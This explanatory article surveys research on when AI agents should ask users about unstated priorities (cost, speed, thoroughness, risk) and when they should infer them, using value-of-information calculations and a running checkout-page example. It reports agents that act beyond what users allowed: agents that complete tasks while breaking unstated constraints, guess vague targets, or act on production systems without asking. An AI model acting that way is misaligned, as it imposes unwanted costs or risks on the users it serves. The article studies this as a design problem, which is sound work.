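# When AI agents should ask about user tradeoffs and when they should infer or assume priorities

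## What an agent must settle when a request leaves priorities open

An AI agent is an AI system that uses tools to carry out a task over many steps. It can run commands, edit files, query databases or spend money, whereas a chatbot only writes a reply. People who give an agent a task usually describe the result they want but say little about what they would give up for it. Suppose the owner of a small online shop types, "Find out why our checkout page is slow and fix it." The agent can start at once, but the request does not specify how much the agent may spend, when the owner needs the fix, how far to investigate, or whether the agent may work on the live shop while customers are paying.

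Each of these gaps changes the work. With a small budget and a deadline tonight, a sensible agent looks for the one slow database query, fixes it and stops. With a week and few restrictions, it might time every step from the click to the payment confirmation and find that a larger problem was making the query slow. Renting a larger server could speed up the page in ten minutes, but the owner would pay for it every month. Testing on the live shop gives the most trustworthy measurements but could lose orders.

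Even an instruction to "keep it cheap" would leave open whether to save money or the user's time. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (2026), a study of how much computation to let a model use on a task, reports that GPT-5.6 Sol at its highest effort averaged $1.24 in usage charges on a set of coding tasks that it always solved. Adding the user's waiting time, valued at the average wage, raises the figure to $4.62. The higher figure assumes that the user sits idle while the model works, but a shop owner with parcels to pack probably wouldn't.

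The question is older than language models. Horvitz's *Principles of Mixed-Initiative User Interfaces* (1999) covers interfaces in which the program and the user can each start or steer the work. It describes LookOut, a Microsoft Research program that read the email a user had open and estimated the probability that the user wanted to schedule something. Depending on that probability and on how much each outcome would help or hinder the user, LookOut did nothing, asked the user, or opened a calendar window with an appointment filled in, which the user had to close if the guess was wrong.

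A wrong guess can now waste much more time because agents can run for longer. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) found that the longest stretches of uninterrupted work by its coding agent, Claude Code, grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes in about three months, though the median stretch lasted only about 45 seconds.

### Underspecified requests

*Safeguarding LLM Agents from Misalignment through Provenance Analysis* (She, Liang and Kang, 2026) calls a request underspecified when it and the available context together do not determine which actions the user intended. In the paper's example, a user tells an agent to "handle" some payment requests, and the agent pays the overdue ones. It could equally have rejected them, notified the user, or asked what to do, because nothing in the context favoured paying.

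She and colleagues distinguish underspecification from ambiguity, which is a property of the language itself. Underspecification also depends on context, so the same words can be underspecified in one place and clear in another. If the shop's code repository contains a file with the rule "all changes go to the test site first, no purchases over $50", the same checkout request leaves two fewer things open.

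From here on, a request is underspecified if it and the available context don't settle what the user wants done or how. To cover priorities, the definition has to include how the work is done as well as which actions are taken. For example, the owner and the agent may agree that the agent should profile the page but differ by three days on when it should stop.

### Missing facts and tradeoff preferences

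A request can leave out facts or priorities. A missing fact is information the task needs, such as which repository holds the checkout code or when the slowdown began. A priority, or tradeoff preference, is how much of one good (money, time, thoroughness, safety) a user would give up for another. Examples include how many dollars a month the owner would pay to cut loading time by a second, and how much risk of a broken payment form the owner would accept to have the fix tonight.

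An agent can often look up the facts it is missing. In *Clarify the User or Verify the World?*, Li, Zhang and colleagues (2026) sorted 19,022 steps from τ-bench, a test in which agents serve retail and airline customers, by where the missing information could be found. In 89.1% of cases it was in the world, in sources such as databases and policies, and in 10.9% it was with the user. In one of their examples, a customer wants a "later" flight. The agent should get the ticket number from the airline's system rather than ask the customer, but no tool returns what the customer means by "later". Priorities account for only part of the 10.9%, which includes unclear intentions of every sort. But even a small number of steps can have a large effect, since one unstated budget can affect everything an agent does afterwards.

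The more important difference is that an agent that carries on without a needed fact often fails visibly, because it cannot find the file or delivers something that plainly does not work. If it assumes the wrong priority, it still finishes the task, and the owner gets a fast checkout page and a server bill he would never have agreed to.

The best evidence for this contrast comes from *AM-Bench* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026), which removed one type of information at a time from 48 computer tasks. It ran five models in each of four harnesses. A harness is the software that supplies a model with context and manages its use of tools.

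| What the agent had | Runs that completed the task | Runs that completed it and kept every constraint |
|---|---|---|
| Full information | 77.0% | 76.5% |
| No goal | 13.8% | 12.5% |
| No context (inputs, sources, how to submit) | 21.0% | 19.4% |
| No constraints | 77.5% | 0.0% |

The row without context is most like a missing fact, and agents completed far fewer tasks in that condition. When the constraints were missing, agents finished as often as usual, but none of their runs were acceptable.

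Agents that stopped to ask received no reply, so some of the uncompleted runs in these figures were agents properly waiting for an answer. The constraints were permissions, access rules and things to preserve, such as whether the agent may touch the live shop. They did not cover money or speed, so the figures are only indirect evidence about tradeoff preferences. The evaluators also held agents to rules that nobody had told them, so the zero measures how rarely an agent stays within an unstated limit by luck or caution. Still, the agents' questions would have done little to uncover the missing constraints. Huang and colleagues estimate that full answers to those questions would have raised success from 12.5% to 36.6% where the goal was missing, but from zero to only 3.2% where the constraints were missing.

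Agents can also overlook missing facts. *Coding Agents Are Guessing* (Ji, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tested coding agents on 69 kinds of DevOps task (running and updating software systems, which is roughly what the shop owner is asking for). When the instruction named a unique target, agents did the right thing and nothing more in 67.9% of the runs in which they acted. With the vaguest references, such as "the old one", this fell to 8.6%, because the agents picked a plausible candidate and went ahead. A missing fact therefore stops the work mainly when the agent can't find a plausible substitute.

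Ji and colleagues' finding about risk matters more for priorities. Agents asked more questions as the target grew vaguer. But when the wording moved the same operation from a contained system to a shared or production one, they acted about as often as before, in 64.0% of runs against 65.5%. Ji and colleagues suggest that an unclear target gives the agent something concrete to ask about, while a danger signal doesn't point to a missing fact. If that is right, an agent working on the checkout page is fairly likely to ask which repository to use and rather unlikely to ask whether it may restart the live payment service. Two of the three models were small, and the danger signal had only two levels, so the result may not carry over to stronger systems.

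Most published tests of clarification withhold facts rather than priorities, partly because of how researchers build them. In *LHAW*, Pu, Lee and colleagues (2026) delete information from well-specified tasks and run agents on what remains, looking for deletions that make agents fail or diverge. They discard a variant if the deletion produces a different but valid task, as when "find me all users between the age of 18-34" becomes "find me all users". This rule is sensible for a test that needs a right answer, but it can also exclude requests with a missing priority. Deleting "spend no more than $200" from the checkout request, for example, still leaves a valid task. The rule doesn't exclude every such request, since Pu and colleagues list a "reasonable" flight with no stated budget among their examples of an unclear constraint.

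### The four routes

When a request leaves priorities open, an agent can ask the user, infer the priorities, use a default, or follow a setting the user chose earlier.

Asking works only when the user is reachable, knows the answer and can give it in the abstract, and when the answer is worth the interruption. A clarifying question is one the agent chooses to ask, unlike an approval prompt, which the product requires. Pu and colleagues identify three drawbacks of asking, which are that the user has to switch attention, the work stalls, and too many questions erode trust. An agent over-asks when the answer does not justify these drawbacks, and under-asks when it goes ahead without asking a question that would have been worth it.

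Users can also be unsure of their own priorities. *AcCoRD* (2026), a benchmark on preferences that emerge or shift during a conversation, includes some that "cannot be elicited through direct questioning". The agent has to show the user what is available before the user can form or express them. If the agent asks the shop owner for a monthly budget for website speed, the owner may well answer "as little as possible", and then gladly pay $30 on hearing that it would halve the wait.

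To infer a user's priorities, an agent needs evidence of the user's past choices or circumstances, and the inference fails when that evidence comes from a situation unlike the present one. *Value of Information* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) includes a direct test of inferring priorities. The agent sees five rounds of a user's flight choices and must predict which of three new flights the same user will prefer, where each flight has eight features such as price, airline and number of stops. The checkout agent has less evidence. A repository in which every past change went through a test site suggests that the owner is careful with the live shop, but it gives no evidence of the owner's priorities about money. The owner may also have been careful in a quiet month and be desperate on the eve of a sale.

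A default is the priority an agent or product acts on when the user has stated none and the agent has inferred none. It works well only if someone has picked a priority that suits most users, and even then the rest get the wrong priority without warning. Every agent has defaults, including some that nobody picked. Ji and colleagues ran different models in the same harness on the same instructions, and DeepSeek-v4 asked a question in 1.7% of runs, while Claude Haiku 4.5 did so in 38.3%. The questions were mostly about unclear targets, so the gap reflects how readily the models guess at facts more than how they weigh cost against speed. Still, an owner who swaps one model for another changes how much guessing goes on in the shop's systems, probably without knowing it.

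An agent can follow a setting only if the user has already adjusted it and it covers the case at hand. This approach fails when the user's choice is out of date, too coarse, or ambiguous. An effort setting controls how much computation a model uses on a task, and an autonomy setting determines which actions an agent may take without approval. If the owner's autonomy setting requires approval for every change to the live shop, the agent handling the checkout request knows it must get approval before making such a change, but it can't learn from either setting how much a faster server is worth to the owner.

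A user can also state a priority without saying how to judge it. In *How Web Research Agents Interpret User Priorities* (2026), agents compared companies for users with different financial priorities. In the growth-priority reports that named a stronger company, the OpenAI agent weighed growth against risk or predictability and favoured Microsoft, while the Anthropic agent looked at how fast each company was growing and favoured Alphabet. Both agents followed the instruction, but they judged growth by different standards. A switch marked "speed first" would also leave the agent to choose the standard.

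### Mixed moves

An agent can state an assumption and continue, instead of stopping for an answer or deciding in silence. *How Specific Do I Need to Be?* (2026), on agents that research a question and write a report, treats this as a separate category from asking and from showing no sign of having recognized the gap. For the checkout page, the agent might write: "I am assuming you want this today, at no new monthly cost, and that I should stay off the live site. Tell me if any of that is wrong." If the assumptions are right, the owner doesn't need to reply. This approach depends on the owner reading the message in time and on the work being reversible. With a research report, a wrong assumption wastes some of the user's reading time at worst, but an assumption that first appears in the closing summary, after the agent has rented the larger server, is of little use.

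The other option is to investigate briefly before asking. The agent spends ten minutes on measurements that change nothing, then reports that one database query causes most of the delay and would take an hour to fix, while the rest comes from the payment provider and would take days. The owner can then decide whether the remaining delay is worth days of work, which is much easier than deciding how thorough to be in general. Similarly, Horvitz recommended in 1999 that a program prefer "doing less" but doing it correctly when it is uncertain. When his program LookOut could not work out the day and hour of a meeting, it opened the calendar at the likely week and let the user take over.

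*How Should Planning Agents ReSHAPE Their Search Space?* (2026) examines agents that write a specification of which plans a user would accept. No system included a meaningful tradeoff between two attributes that mattered to the user in more than 39% of its final specifications. The agents used three quarters of their actions to ask questions and check their own work, and a tenth to show the user a plan. Asking questions barely changed the range of plans under consideration, but users' reactions to concrete plans gave the agents information they could not recover by themselves.

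The benefit has limits. A method that showed users plans from outside the current specification nearly doubled the same model's score for matching the acceptable plans, but users accepted the final plans no more often than without it. A first pass also takes time and money, so the checkout agent still needs a default for how long to look before it reports.

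## Calculating whether a question is worth asking

A question is worth asking when the agent can expect the answer to improve its work enough to justify the burden on the user. In the 1960s, decision theorists worked out how to measure this expected improvement, which they called the value of information. Dong and colleagues adapted the idea to language-model agents. The calculation treats missing facts and tradeoff preferences alike, because it depends only on how much the agent's uncertainty affects the result. However, most of the experiments are about facts.

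### From a belief to a decision

Write θ for what the user wants and b(θ) for the probability the agent gives it. These probabilities together are the agent's belief. The utility U(θ, a) is how good action a turns out to be for a user who wants θ. Since the agent doesn't know θ, it averages over the possibilities, which gives the expected utility of the action:

EU(a) = Σ b(θ) · U(θ, a)

An agent that has to act now should pick the action with the highest expected utility. That action's expected utility is the value of acting now, V(b).

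Suppose the agent asks question q first. Each possible answer y would change its belief, and perhaps its choice of action. The agent does not know which answer it will get, so it works out the value of the best action after each one and weights it by the probability p(y) of that answer:

V(after q) = Σ p(y) · V(b given y)

The value of information is the difference:

VoI(q) = V(after q) − V(b)

Dong and colleagues then subtract a penalty c from the value of each question. The agent asks the question with the highest net value, updates its belief and repeats the calculation. It acts once no question is worth more than c. The penalty must be on the same scale as the utilities, so c = 1 means that an interruption is as bad for the user as a result that is one point worse.

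### The checkout page in numbers

The shop owner who wants a faster checkout page might want a quick pass (fix the one slow query and stop) or a deep one (time every step and find out what is really wrong). Let p be the probability that he wants the quick pass, and suppose the utilities are these:

| | Owner wants it quick | Owner wants it thorough |
|---|---|---|
| Quick pass | 10 | 0 |
| Deep pass | 4 | 10 |

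The quick pass has an expected utility of 10p and the deep pass 10 − 6p. At p = 0.7 these are 7 and 5.8, so an agent that acts without asking should do the quick pass. If it asks and the owner answers correctly, it does the right pass either way and gets 10. Asking therefore adds 3, which is more than c = 1, so the agent should ask.

More generally, the question adds 10(1 − p) if the agent would otherwise do the quick pass, and 6p if it would otherwise do the deep one. The question is worth the most, 3.75, at p = 0.625, where the two passes have equal expected value. With c = 1, asking is worthwhile only when p is between about 0.17 and 0.9. Outside that range, the agent may still choose the wrong pass, but not often enough to justify the interruption.

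The same figure is also the agent's expected regret if it acts without asking. At p = 0.7, three owners in ten want a thorough job, and the quick pass falls 10 points short for each of them, which averages to 3 points across all owners. *Act or Clarify?* (2026) uses expected regret in this way to model how people choose between acting and asking.

Stakes matter as much as uncertainty. At p = 0.95 the question adds only 0.5, so the agent should proceed without asking. But suppose a sale starts tomorrow, and a quick pass would leave in place a fault that would lose an owner who wants thorough work 40 points in orders. The quick pass is now worth 9.5 − 2 = 7.5. It is still the best immediate choice, but the question now adds 2.5, so the agent should ask, even though it is as sure of the owner's wishes as before. An agent following a rule such as "ask when less than 90% sure" would not ask here,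 or even in the extreme case, where the action is irreversible.

A good compromise reduces the need to ask. Suppose the agent can work in stages, fixing the query first and continuing only if the measurements justify it. Suppose this approach is worth 9 to the quick owner and 8 to the thorough one. At p = 0.7 it is worth 8.7 on average, so asking adds 1.3 instead of 3. If c = 1, asking is still slightly better. If c = 1.5, the staged option narrows the range of p in which the agent should ask from 0.25–0.85 to 0.25–0.5.

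### Horvitz's thresholds

Horvitz got to a rule of the same shape in 1999 by a simpler route. His program LookOut was uncertain about one thing, whether the user wanted to schedule a meeting. He gave a utility to each of four outcomes, since the program could act or not and the user could want it or not. Plotted against the probability that the user wants the service, the expected utility of acting is a straight line, and so is that of doing nothing. They cross at a threshold p*, above which the program should act. If B is what the user gains from a wanted action and L is what the user loses from an unwanted one, both compared with doing nothing, then

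p* = L / (L + B)

Horvitz then added a third line, for asking. An unneeded question usually does less harm than an unwanted action, and asking before a wanted action is usually a little worse than acting without asking. The line for asking can therefore be the highest of the three in the middle of the range, which produces two thresholds. The program does nothing below the lower threshold, asks between the two, and acts above the upper one.

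The limits of 0.17 and 0.9 in the checkout example are thresholds of this kind, with the deep pass replacing doing nothing. Asking is worth 10 for the right pass minus 1 for the interruption (c), or 9 whatever the owner wants. Its value is therefore a flat line, which crosses the deep-pass line at 0.17 and the quick-pass line at 0.9. If c rises above 3.75, the flat line drops below the point where the other two meet, and the agent should never ask.

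Horvitz directly assigned a utility to asking, whereas Dong and colleagues calculate it from what the agent would do after each answer. Their method can therefore compare questions about several uncertainties that cannot all be represented on one axis. *Proactive Service Agents* (2026) treats Horvitz's analysis as one case of a broader decision problem, in which asking does not have to fall between doing nothing and acting.

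Thresholds are easier to use, though. Designers or users can set them without calculating anything, and LookOut let its users enter either the utilities or the two thresholds. Thresholds also adjust sensibly to the user's situation. The threshold for acting rises when the user is deep in another task, because an unwanted action then does more harm, and falls when the user is in a hurry, because inaction then does more harm.

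### Letting a language model supply the probabilities

In LookOut, a text classifier trained on about a thousand emails supplied the probability. Dong and colleagues use a language model instead. For flights, the model reads a user's past choices and estimates, for each feature such as price, the probability that the user prefers it lower, prefers it higher or doesn't care. To predict the answer to a draft question, the model works out what the user would reply under each hypothesis and weights each reply by the hypothesis's current probability. In a game of guessing an animal, it marks each animal on the list yes, no or maybe. The program then adds the imagined question and answer to the conversation and has the model re-estimate the probabilities. It uses only yes/no and multiple-choice questions because an open question has too many possible answers to add up.

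Dong and colleagues tested GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Flash on four tasks. Two were guessing games about facts, where correctly identifying one of 100 animals earned 1 point and correctly diagnosing one of 15 medical conditions earned 10. An online shopping task removed details such as colour and size from the request, which is closer to withholding facts than priorities. Only the flight task was about priorities. The competing methods asked nothing, asked a fixed number of questions, told the model to ask when it needed to, or kept asking until the model's stated confidence reached a threshold the researchers had tuned.

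The flight results for GPT-4.1 are the most relevant here. The last column subtracts 0.01 per question.

| Method | Reward | Questions per user | Score |
|---|---|---|---|
| No questions | 0.17 | 0 | 0.17 |
| Model decides when to ask | 0.20 | 0.56 | 0.20 |
| Confidence threshold of 0.9 | 0.24 | 2.82 | 0.21 |
| Four questions for everyone | 0.36 | 4 | 0.32 |
| Value of information | 0.36 | 1.49 | 0.35 |

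Calculating whether a question was worth asking worked as well for users as asking four questions, and it took fewer than half as many questions. Telling the model to use its judgement about whether to ask was barely better than not asking.

Dong and colleagues report that their method matched or beat the best tuned competitor in 18 of 20 conditions. The two clear losses came with Gemini on the combined guessing games, at penalties of 0.10 and 0.20 per question, the only tests with penalties that high. At 0.20 the agent scored −0.96, while never asking would have scored 0. The paper's tables also show smaller shortfalls with GPT-4.1. In the guessing games at a penalty of 0.01, using the whole allowance of questions scored 14.40, against 14.14 for the method. In the shopping task at 0.05, asking nothing scored 0.54, against 0.52 for the method. The largest reported lead, 1.36 points on a scale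 that appears to run to 20, is for Gemini on the guessing games at a penalty of 0.05, but a second table for the same model, games and penalty gives a lead of only 0.26. The method looks like a good way to avoid tuning a threshold for every task, but the evidence for it is weakest when the penalty for asking is high.

*Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) tested a similar method on household preferences. The agent had to cook for a simulated user, a language model given preferences that the agent wasn't told, such as non-dairy milk or drinks served first. With users unlike any it had seen, the agent satisfied 49.5% of preferences, about as many as an agent that always asked, while asking one eleventh as many questions. Given examples of other users' preferences, it reached 56.0%. The researchers had set the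 penalty for asking a question close to zero, so the agent asked few questions mainly because it expected most answers to make no difference. Few of these preferences are tradeoffs, since a cook can serve the drinks first without giving up anything else.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues also tested the older idea of asking whichever question most reduces uncertainty. On ambiguous factual questions, with GPT-5.4-mini, methods based on this idea were about as accurate as theirs but asked 1.3 to 2.8 times as many questions. An agent can reduce its uncertainty about a user by learning things that don't affect the task.

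### When no answer would change the action

If the same action is best whatever the user replies, asking has no value, and the agent can determine this without estimating probabilities. *Ask, Relax, or Act?* (Li, Lin and colleagues, 2026) turns this into a rule. The agent considers every preference consistent with what the user has said. If some action is acceptable under all of them, the agent takes it. If each preference could be satisfied but no single action is acceptable under all of them, it asks. If nothing can satisfy the request, it proposes the smallest permitted change to the constraints.

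In one of the paper's examples, four people are choosing between four apartments and want the one that leaves the least satisfied resident best off. The example has two versions, and in each the agent knows how everyone ranks the apartments except for one missing comparison. If one resident's preference between the first and third apartments is missing, the first apartment wins either way, so the agent should take it. If the same resident's preference between the first and second is missing, the winner depends on the answer, so the agent should ask.

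Suppose instead that the group insists on a rent of at most 7,000 and a commute of at most 18 minutes, and no apartment offers both. Learning more about the rankings can't help. The agent has to suggest raising the rent limit to 10,000 or accepting a commute of 52 minutes. The benchmark counts either suggestion as correct, but for the people who will live there, the choice depends on how they weigh rent against commuting time. The checkout request, "tonight, at no extra cost, without touching the live shop", may also be impossible to satisfy. In that case, the agent can help by telling the owner which condition he would have to give up.

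Li and colleagues built 8,640 prompts about apartments, meetings, allocating objects and matching two groups, and compared four models on the same 4,320 prompts. Each prompt is paired with one that looks similar, but the model should act on one and ask or propose a change in response to the other. A solver, not a human or model judge, determines the right decision.

| Model | Right decision | Both prompts of a pair right | Right decision and accepted content |
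|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 92.6% | 85.6% | 50.8% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91.5% | 83.0% | 51.2% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 87.3% | 76.4% | 31.1% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 83.5% | 70.4% | 32.5% |

The figures in the last column are low largely because the checker did not accept the format of some answers. When the prompt specified the required fields, GPT-6 Astra's figure rose to 94.4%.

Most of the errors were on prompts where the model should have acted. These prompts accounted for 303 of GPT-6 Astra's 321 wrong decisions and 468 of Claude Sonnet 5's 551. The coding agents that Ji and colleagues observed made the opposite error, guessing at vague targets. A likely reason for the difference is that these prompts show the gap openly and list asking as a permitted response, whereas an agent in the middle of a task has to notice the gap itself.

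Li and colleagues reduced the errors by asking the models to support their decision with evidence, such as the best action under each possible preference. Together with the clearer format, this raised the share of pairs answered entirely correctly from 85.7% to 95.2% for GPT-6 Astra and from 74.1% to 88.7% for Claude Sonnet 5. Before asking a user, an agent can likewise write down what it would do after each answer and check whether the plans differ.

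Li and colleagues make clear that the rule ignores how likely each preference is and the downside of asking. For the choice between a quick and a deep pass, it requires a question even at p = 0.99, where asking adds only 0.1 points. The result also depends on what counts as acceptable. If only the best result will do, the staged pass suits neither owner and the agent must ask. If anything worth 8 or more is acceptable, the staged pass suits both and the agent should go ahead. The rule is therefore most useful as a first filter, since it removes questions that could not matter even if asking had no downside. The agent can then weigh the probabilities and the downside of asking to decide which of the remaining questions to ask.

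### Wrong beliefs and wrong answers

With correct probabilities, an agent that follows the calculation will do at least as well on average as one that never asks, so Gemini's negative score at the highest penalty suggests that it overestimated the value of its questions. GPT-4.1 made the opposite error on flights. When Dong and colleagues raised the penalty to 0.05 per question, it went from 1.49 questions per user to 0.82 and scored 0.25, but it would have scored 0.28 if it had kept asking 1.49.

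Dong and colleagues checked the beliefs by comparing each model's confidence in its top guess with how often that guess was right. Confidence matched accuracy reasonably well for animals and less well for diagnoses. This is a loose test because the calculation uses the whole distribution, not just the top guess.

In the checkout example, overconfidence loses more points than underconfidence. Suppose the agent believes p = 0.95, but owners like this one want the quick pass only 70% of the time. It doesn't ask, and it averages 7 points instead of the 9 it would have averaged by asking. If the agent believes p = 0.7 and the truth is 0.95, it asks needlessly and averages 9 points instead of 9.5. The utilities can also be wrong. The experiments were easier than real life in this respect because the guessing games had fixed rewards, whereas no one tells a real agent that a botched sale is worth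 −40.

The user's answer may also be wrong. *CAPTURE* (2026), on telling real changes in a user's preferences from false ones planted in an agent's memory, proves a condition for when to ask about a choice between two options. If a mistake counts as a loss of 1, the agent should ask only when its chance of error without asking is greater than the loss from asking plus the error rate of the answer. This theorem doesn't measure how accurate users are. If the shop owner's answer is wrong one time in ten, the question at p = 0.7 adds 2.28 points rather than 3. People probably misreport priorities, such as a monthly budget, more often than facts.

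### Looking only one question ahead

Both methods value a question as if the agent would act right after the answer, so they can miss questions that are useful only together. Suppose that renting a larger server is worth 10 points if the owner is both in a hurry and happy to pay every month, and −10 otherwise, while the ordinary fix is always worth 6. Each condition holds half the time, independently. If the agent learns only that one condition holds, the server is worth 0 on average, so the agent stays with the ordinary fix. Each question alone is therefore worth nothing, and the agent asks neither. Together they are worth 1 point, because a quarter of the time the agent would switch from an option worth 6 to one worth 10. If asking each question lowers the result by 0.3 points, the agent should ask whether the owner is in a hurry, and ask about the monthly payment only if the answer is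 yes.

Dong and colleagues print part of a diagnosis that gives a similar example. The first three questions had estimated values of 0.6, 0.34 and 2.15, all above the penalty of 0.05 per question, so the agent kept asking. With a penalty of 0.5, it would have stopped at the second question and never reached the third, which had the highest value of the three.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues use a one-step estimate, which they call "tractable but myopic", because planning over whole conversations takes too much computation. Some newer benchmarks make the problem measurable. *From Questions to Decisions* (2026) uses a solver to compute how much each missing fact can change the best decision, both on its own and once other facts are known. *One More Turn, Less Regret* (2026) evaluates the conversation as a whole, including whether the model stops asking at the right time. *Ask Early, Ask Late, Ask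 Right* (2026) points out that frameworks like Dong and colleagues' predict that a question's value depends on when the agent asks it, but do not measure the effect.

Nguyen-Hien and colleagues look further ahead in one respect, because their agent allows for the user correcting it afterwards, so acting can reveal as much as asking. In the checkout example, the agent could do the quick pass and let a dissatisfied owner send it back for the deep one. At p = 0.7, the owner would send it back three times in ten, so acting first beats asking a question with a 1-point penalty unless the penalty to the owner for each correction is more than about 3.3 points. In their test on factual questions with a small model, theirs was the only method that needed fewer questions and corrections in total once the simulated user could correct it. The reasoning fails if the first attempt does damage or if the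 owner doesn't notice the mistake, which is more likely with a wrong priority than with a wrong fact.

### Who sets the cost

The result depends heavily on c, which the agent has no obvious way of knowing. An owner waiting at his desk for the agent might put an interruption at 0.2 points, which makes the question worth asking whenever p is between about 0.03 and 0.98. If he is serving a queue of customers and puts an interruption at 4 points, the question is never worth asking.

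Dong and colleagues assign the same cost to every question, whether it is the first or the tenth, and whether it asks "which repository?" or "how much is a second of loading time worth to you?" They describe this as a first approximation and note that the rule would work with any other cost function. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues let the user configure the cost. In one of their tests, messages have no cost up to a word budget and a rising cost beyond it. A long question is probably more tiring than a short one, but a word count doesn't measure how busy the reader is.

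The burden of a question depends on a tradeoff preference too: how much better a result the user would give up to be left alone. Asking about this preference imposes some of that burden, so the agent has to infer it, as Horvitz proposed with models of a user's attention, or take it from a default or a setting. In their experiments, Dong and colleagues and Nguyen-Hien and colleagues set the burden themselves and had a program or a language model answer the questions. Their results show that an agent can limit its questions for a given burden, but not that the chosen value matches what real people feel. In at least one later test, a rule for asking based on the value of information did not reduce the demand on users' attention.

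## Noticing that a priority has been left open

An agent can estimate the value of an answer only after it notices that there is something to ask. In the checkout example, the calculation began with two possibilities, a quick pass and a deep one. An agent that never considers the deep pass implicitly assigns the quick one a probability of 1, so it sees no reason to ask.

### Two kinds of uncertainty

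An agent can be unsure what the user wants or unsure whether it can deliver it. *Structured Uncertainty guided Clarification for LLM Agents* (Suri, Mathur and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes specification uncertainty, which is doubt about what the user wants, from model uncertainty, which comes from the language model's own predictions. Asking the user can remove specification uncertainty, but it does little about a hard bug, which calls for more testing, a stronger model or a warning to the user.

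A single confidence score combines uncertainty about the request with uncertainty about the fix. Suppose the checkout agent is 57% confident that the owner will be happy with the result. It might be 95% sure that it has understood the request and 60% sure that it can fix the fault, or the other way round, since 0.95 × 0.6 = 0.57. A perfect answer from the owner about the request would raise the agent's overall confidence to only 60% in the first case, but to 95% in the second. A rule such as "ask below 70%" would make the agent ask in both cases.

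An agent's confidence score can also be high when the request is underspecified. Matsnev (2026), in *Uncertainty Decomposition for Clarification Seeking in LLM Agents*, points out that an agent may pick an arbitrary interpretation and then report high confidence in carrying it out. For example, an agent that has decided to rent a larger server can be almost certain that it knows how to rent one, even if the request left that choice open.

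Running the model several times and looking for disagreement has a similar weakness. ClarifyGPT, a coding method, writes several programs for the same request and asks questions when they behave differently. Fang, Li and colleagues (2026) tested it with four models in *CONTRA* and found that, on average, only 17% of its questions matched a needed question that it had not already covered. They note that even when the request is clear, programs can behave differently because some contain mistakes.

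*Decomposing Uncertainty for Large Language Models through Input Clarification Ensembling* (2023) describes an early way to tell whether a model is uncertain because the request is ambiguous or because the model lacks knowledge. The model writes several clarified versions of the request and answers each one. If the answers differ between versions, the request was ambiguous. This takes several model calls, which Matsnev considers too slow and expensive to repeat at every step of a long task.

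### Looking for empty slots in a tool call

Suri and colleagues look for the gap in the tool call instead. A tool has named parameters, and each parameter has a set of values it can take. Their system, SAGE-Agent, has a language model write candidate calls and mark any parameter it cannot determine as unknown. A program then gives each call a certainty score by multiplying one number per parameter:

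- 1 if the parameter has a value
- 1/n if it is unknown and has n possible values
- 0.0001 if it is unknown and the possible values are unlimited

Suppose the checkout agent has a tool that restarts one of four services, in the live or the test environment. If both parameters are unknown, the call's certainty is 1/4 × 1/2 = 0.125. Once the owner says "the payment service", the certainty rises to 0.5.

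If no call is certain enough to execute, the model drafts questions about particular parameters. The program scores each question by how much the answer is expected to raise the certainty of the best call, minus a penalty for each earlier question about the same parameter. The agent asks the highest-scoring question, uses the answer to narrow the possible values, and repeats. It acts when the best score is small compared with its current certainty, or when it reaches its question limit. This is a version of the value-of-information calculation, but it treats all wrong calls as equally bad and doesn't penalize the first question about a parameter.

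To test the system, Suri and colleagues built ClarifyBench, which covers documents, vehicle controls, share trading, travel and file systems. For the ambiguous document tasks, they took successful tool calls, hid up to three values, and had GPT-4o write requests that left those values out. A simulated user with access to the hidden values answered the agent's questions. Almost all of the hidden values are facts, such as a page number or a file name.

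With GPT-4o on the 213 ambiguous tasks, SAGE-Agent got 59.7% of tool calls right and asked 1.39 questions per task. The best competitor, which had the same tool descriptions in its prompt, got 55.7% right with 2.56 questions, and the simplest competitor got 42.9% right with 2.68. The paper's headline gain of 7–39% is relative, equal to 4 to 17 percentage points. Results varied widely across tasks, so the 4-point lead is not very reliable, but the reduction in questions is large. Even on tasks that left nothing out, SAGE-Agent asked an average of 1.08 questions, about half as many as its nearest competitor.

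The formula separates the two uncertainties less cleanly than it appears to. It treats a parameter as certain whenever the model has filled it in, even with a guess. In a related experiment that trained models with this score, the instructions told the model it "can assume defaults where needed". The score also measures how many values are possible, not how much the choice matters. An unknown free-text label for the restart log therefore has a certainty of 0.0001, while the more important choice between live and test has 0.5.

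### Asking the model for two scores

Matsnev's method needs no list of parameters. At every step, the prompt tells the model to report how sure it is that its next action will help and, separately, how far the request is underspecified. The scale for the request has three fixed points:

- 0 means that the request has exactly one correct solution.
- 0.5 means that it leaves open at least one choice on which the user probably has an unstated preference.
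- 1 means that critical details are missing.

The model gives this score before it chooses an action, and it must ask for clarification if the score is 0.5 or higher. Both scores and the reasons for them stay in the agent's history.

Matsnev tested the method with five models on two simulated tasks, shopping online and moving objects around a house. He made half of the requests underspecified by deleting details such as colour from the shopping requests and turning the household ones into requests like "put a mug somewhere". The competing agents could all ask questions. They reported a single confidence score and either discarded it after each step or kept it in their history.

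The table gives the F1 score averaged over the five models. F1 is high only if the agent asks on most of the underspecified tasks and rarely asks on the others. The last column gives the calculated score for an agent that asks on every task.

| Task | One score, forgotten | One score, remembered | Two scores | Always ask |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Shopping | 0.18 | 0.21 | 0.46 | 0.67 |
| Household | 0.39 | 0.50 | 0.68 | 0.67 |

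Agents using two scores clearly did better than those using one, but on shopping they still did worse than an agent that always asks. They classified 49% of the shopping requests correctly, about the same as tossing a coin, and 68% of the household ones. It is also unclear how much of the improvement comes from the second score. The new prompt told the model to "be meticulous", explained at length what to look for and required it to ask above the threshold, while the competitors' prompts only told them to seek clarification if the goal was ambiguous.

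The same number means different things from different models. When Matsnev raised the threshold from 0.5 to 0.75 on the household tasks, DeepSeek-v3.2-exp improved from 0.72 to 0.88, while GPT-5.1 fell from 0.64 to 0.07 because it almost stopped asking. Developers would have to reset the threshold whenever they changed models.

Matsnev also reports that agents completed slightly fewer tasks when they had more uncertainty to assess. Average success across all the tests fell from 28.6% with one forgotten score to 27.0% with two. He attributes this to the model spending its reasoning on whether the request was clear instead of on the task. The average drop is small enough that it could be chance, though GPT-5.1's success rate fell from 32.1% to 19.2% on one set of simulated website tasks.

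### Giving detection to a separate agent

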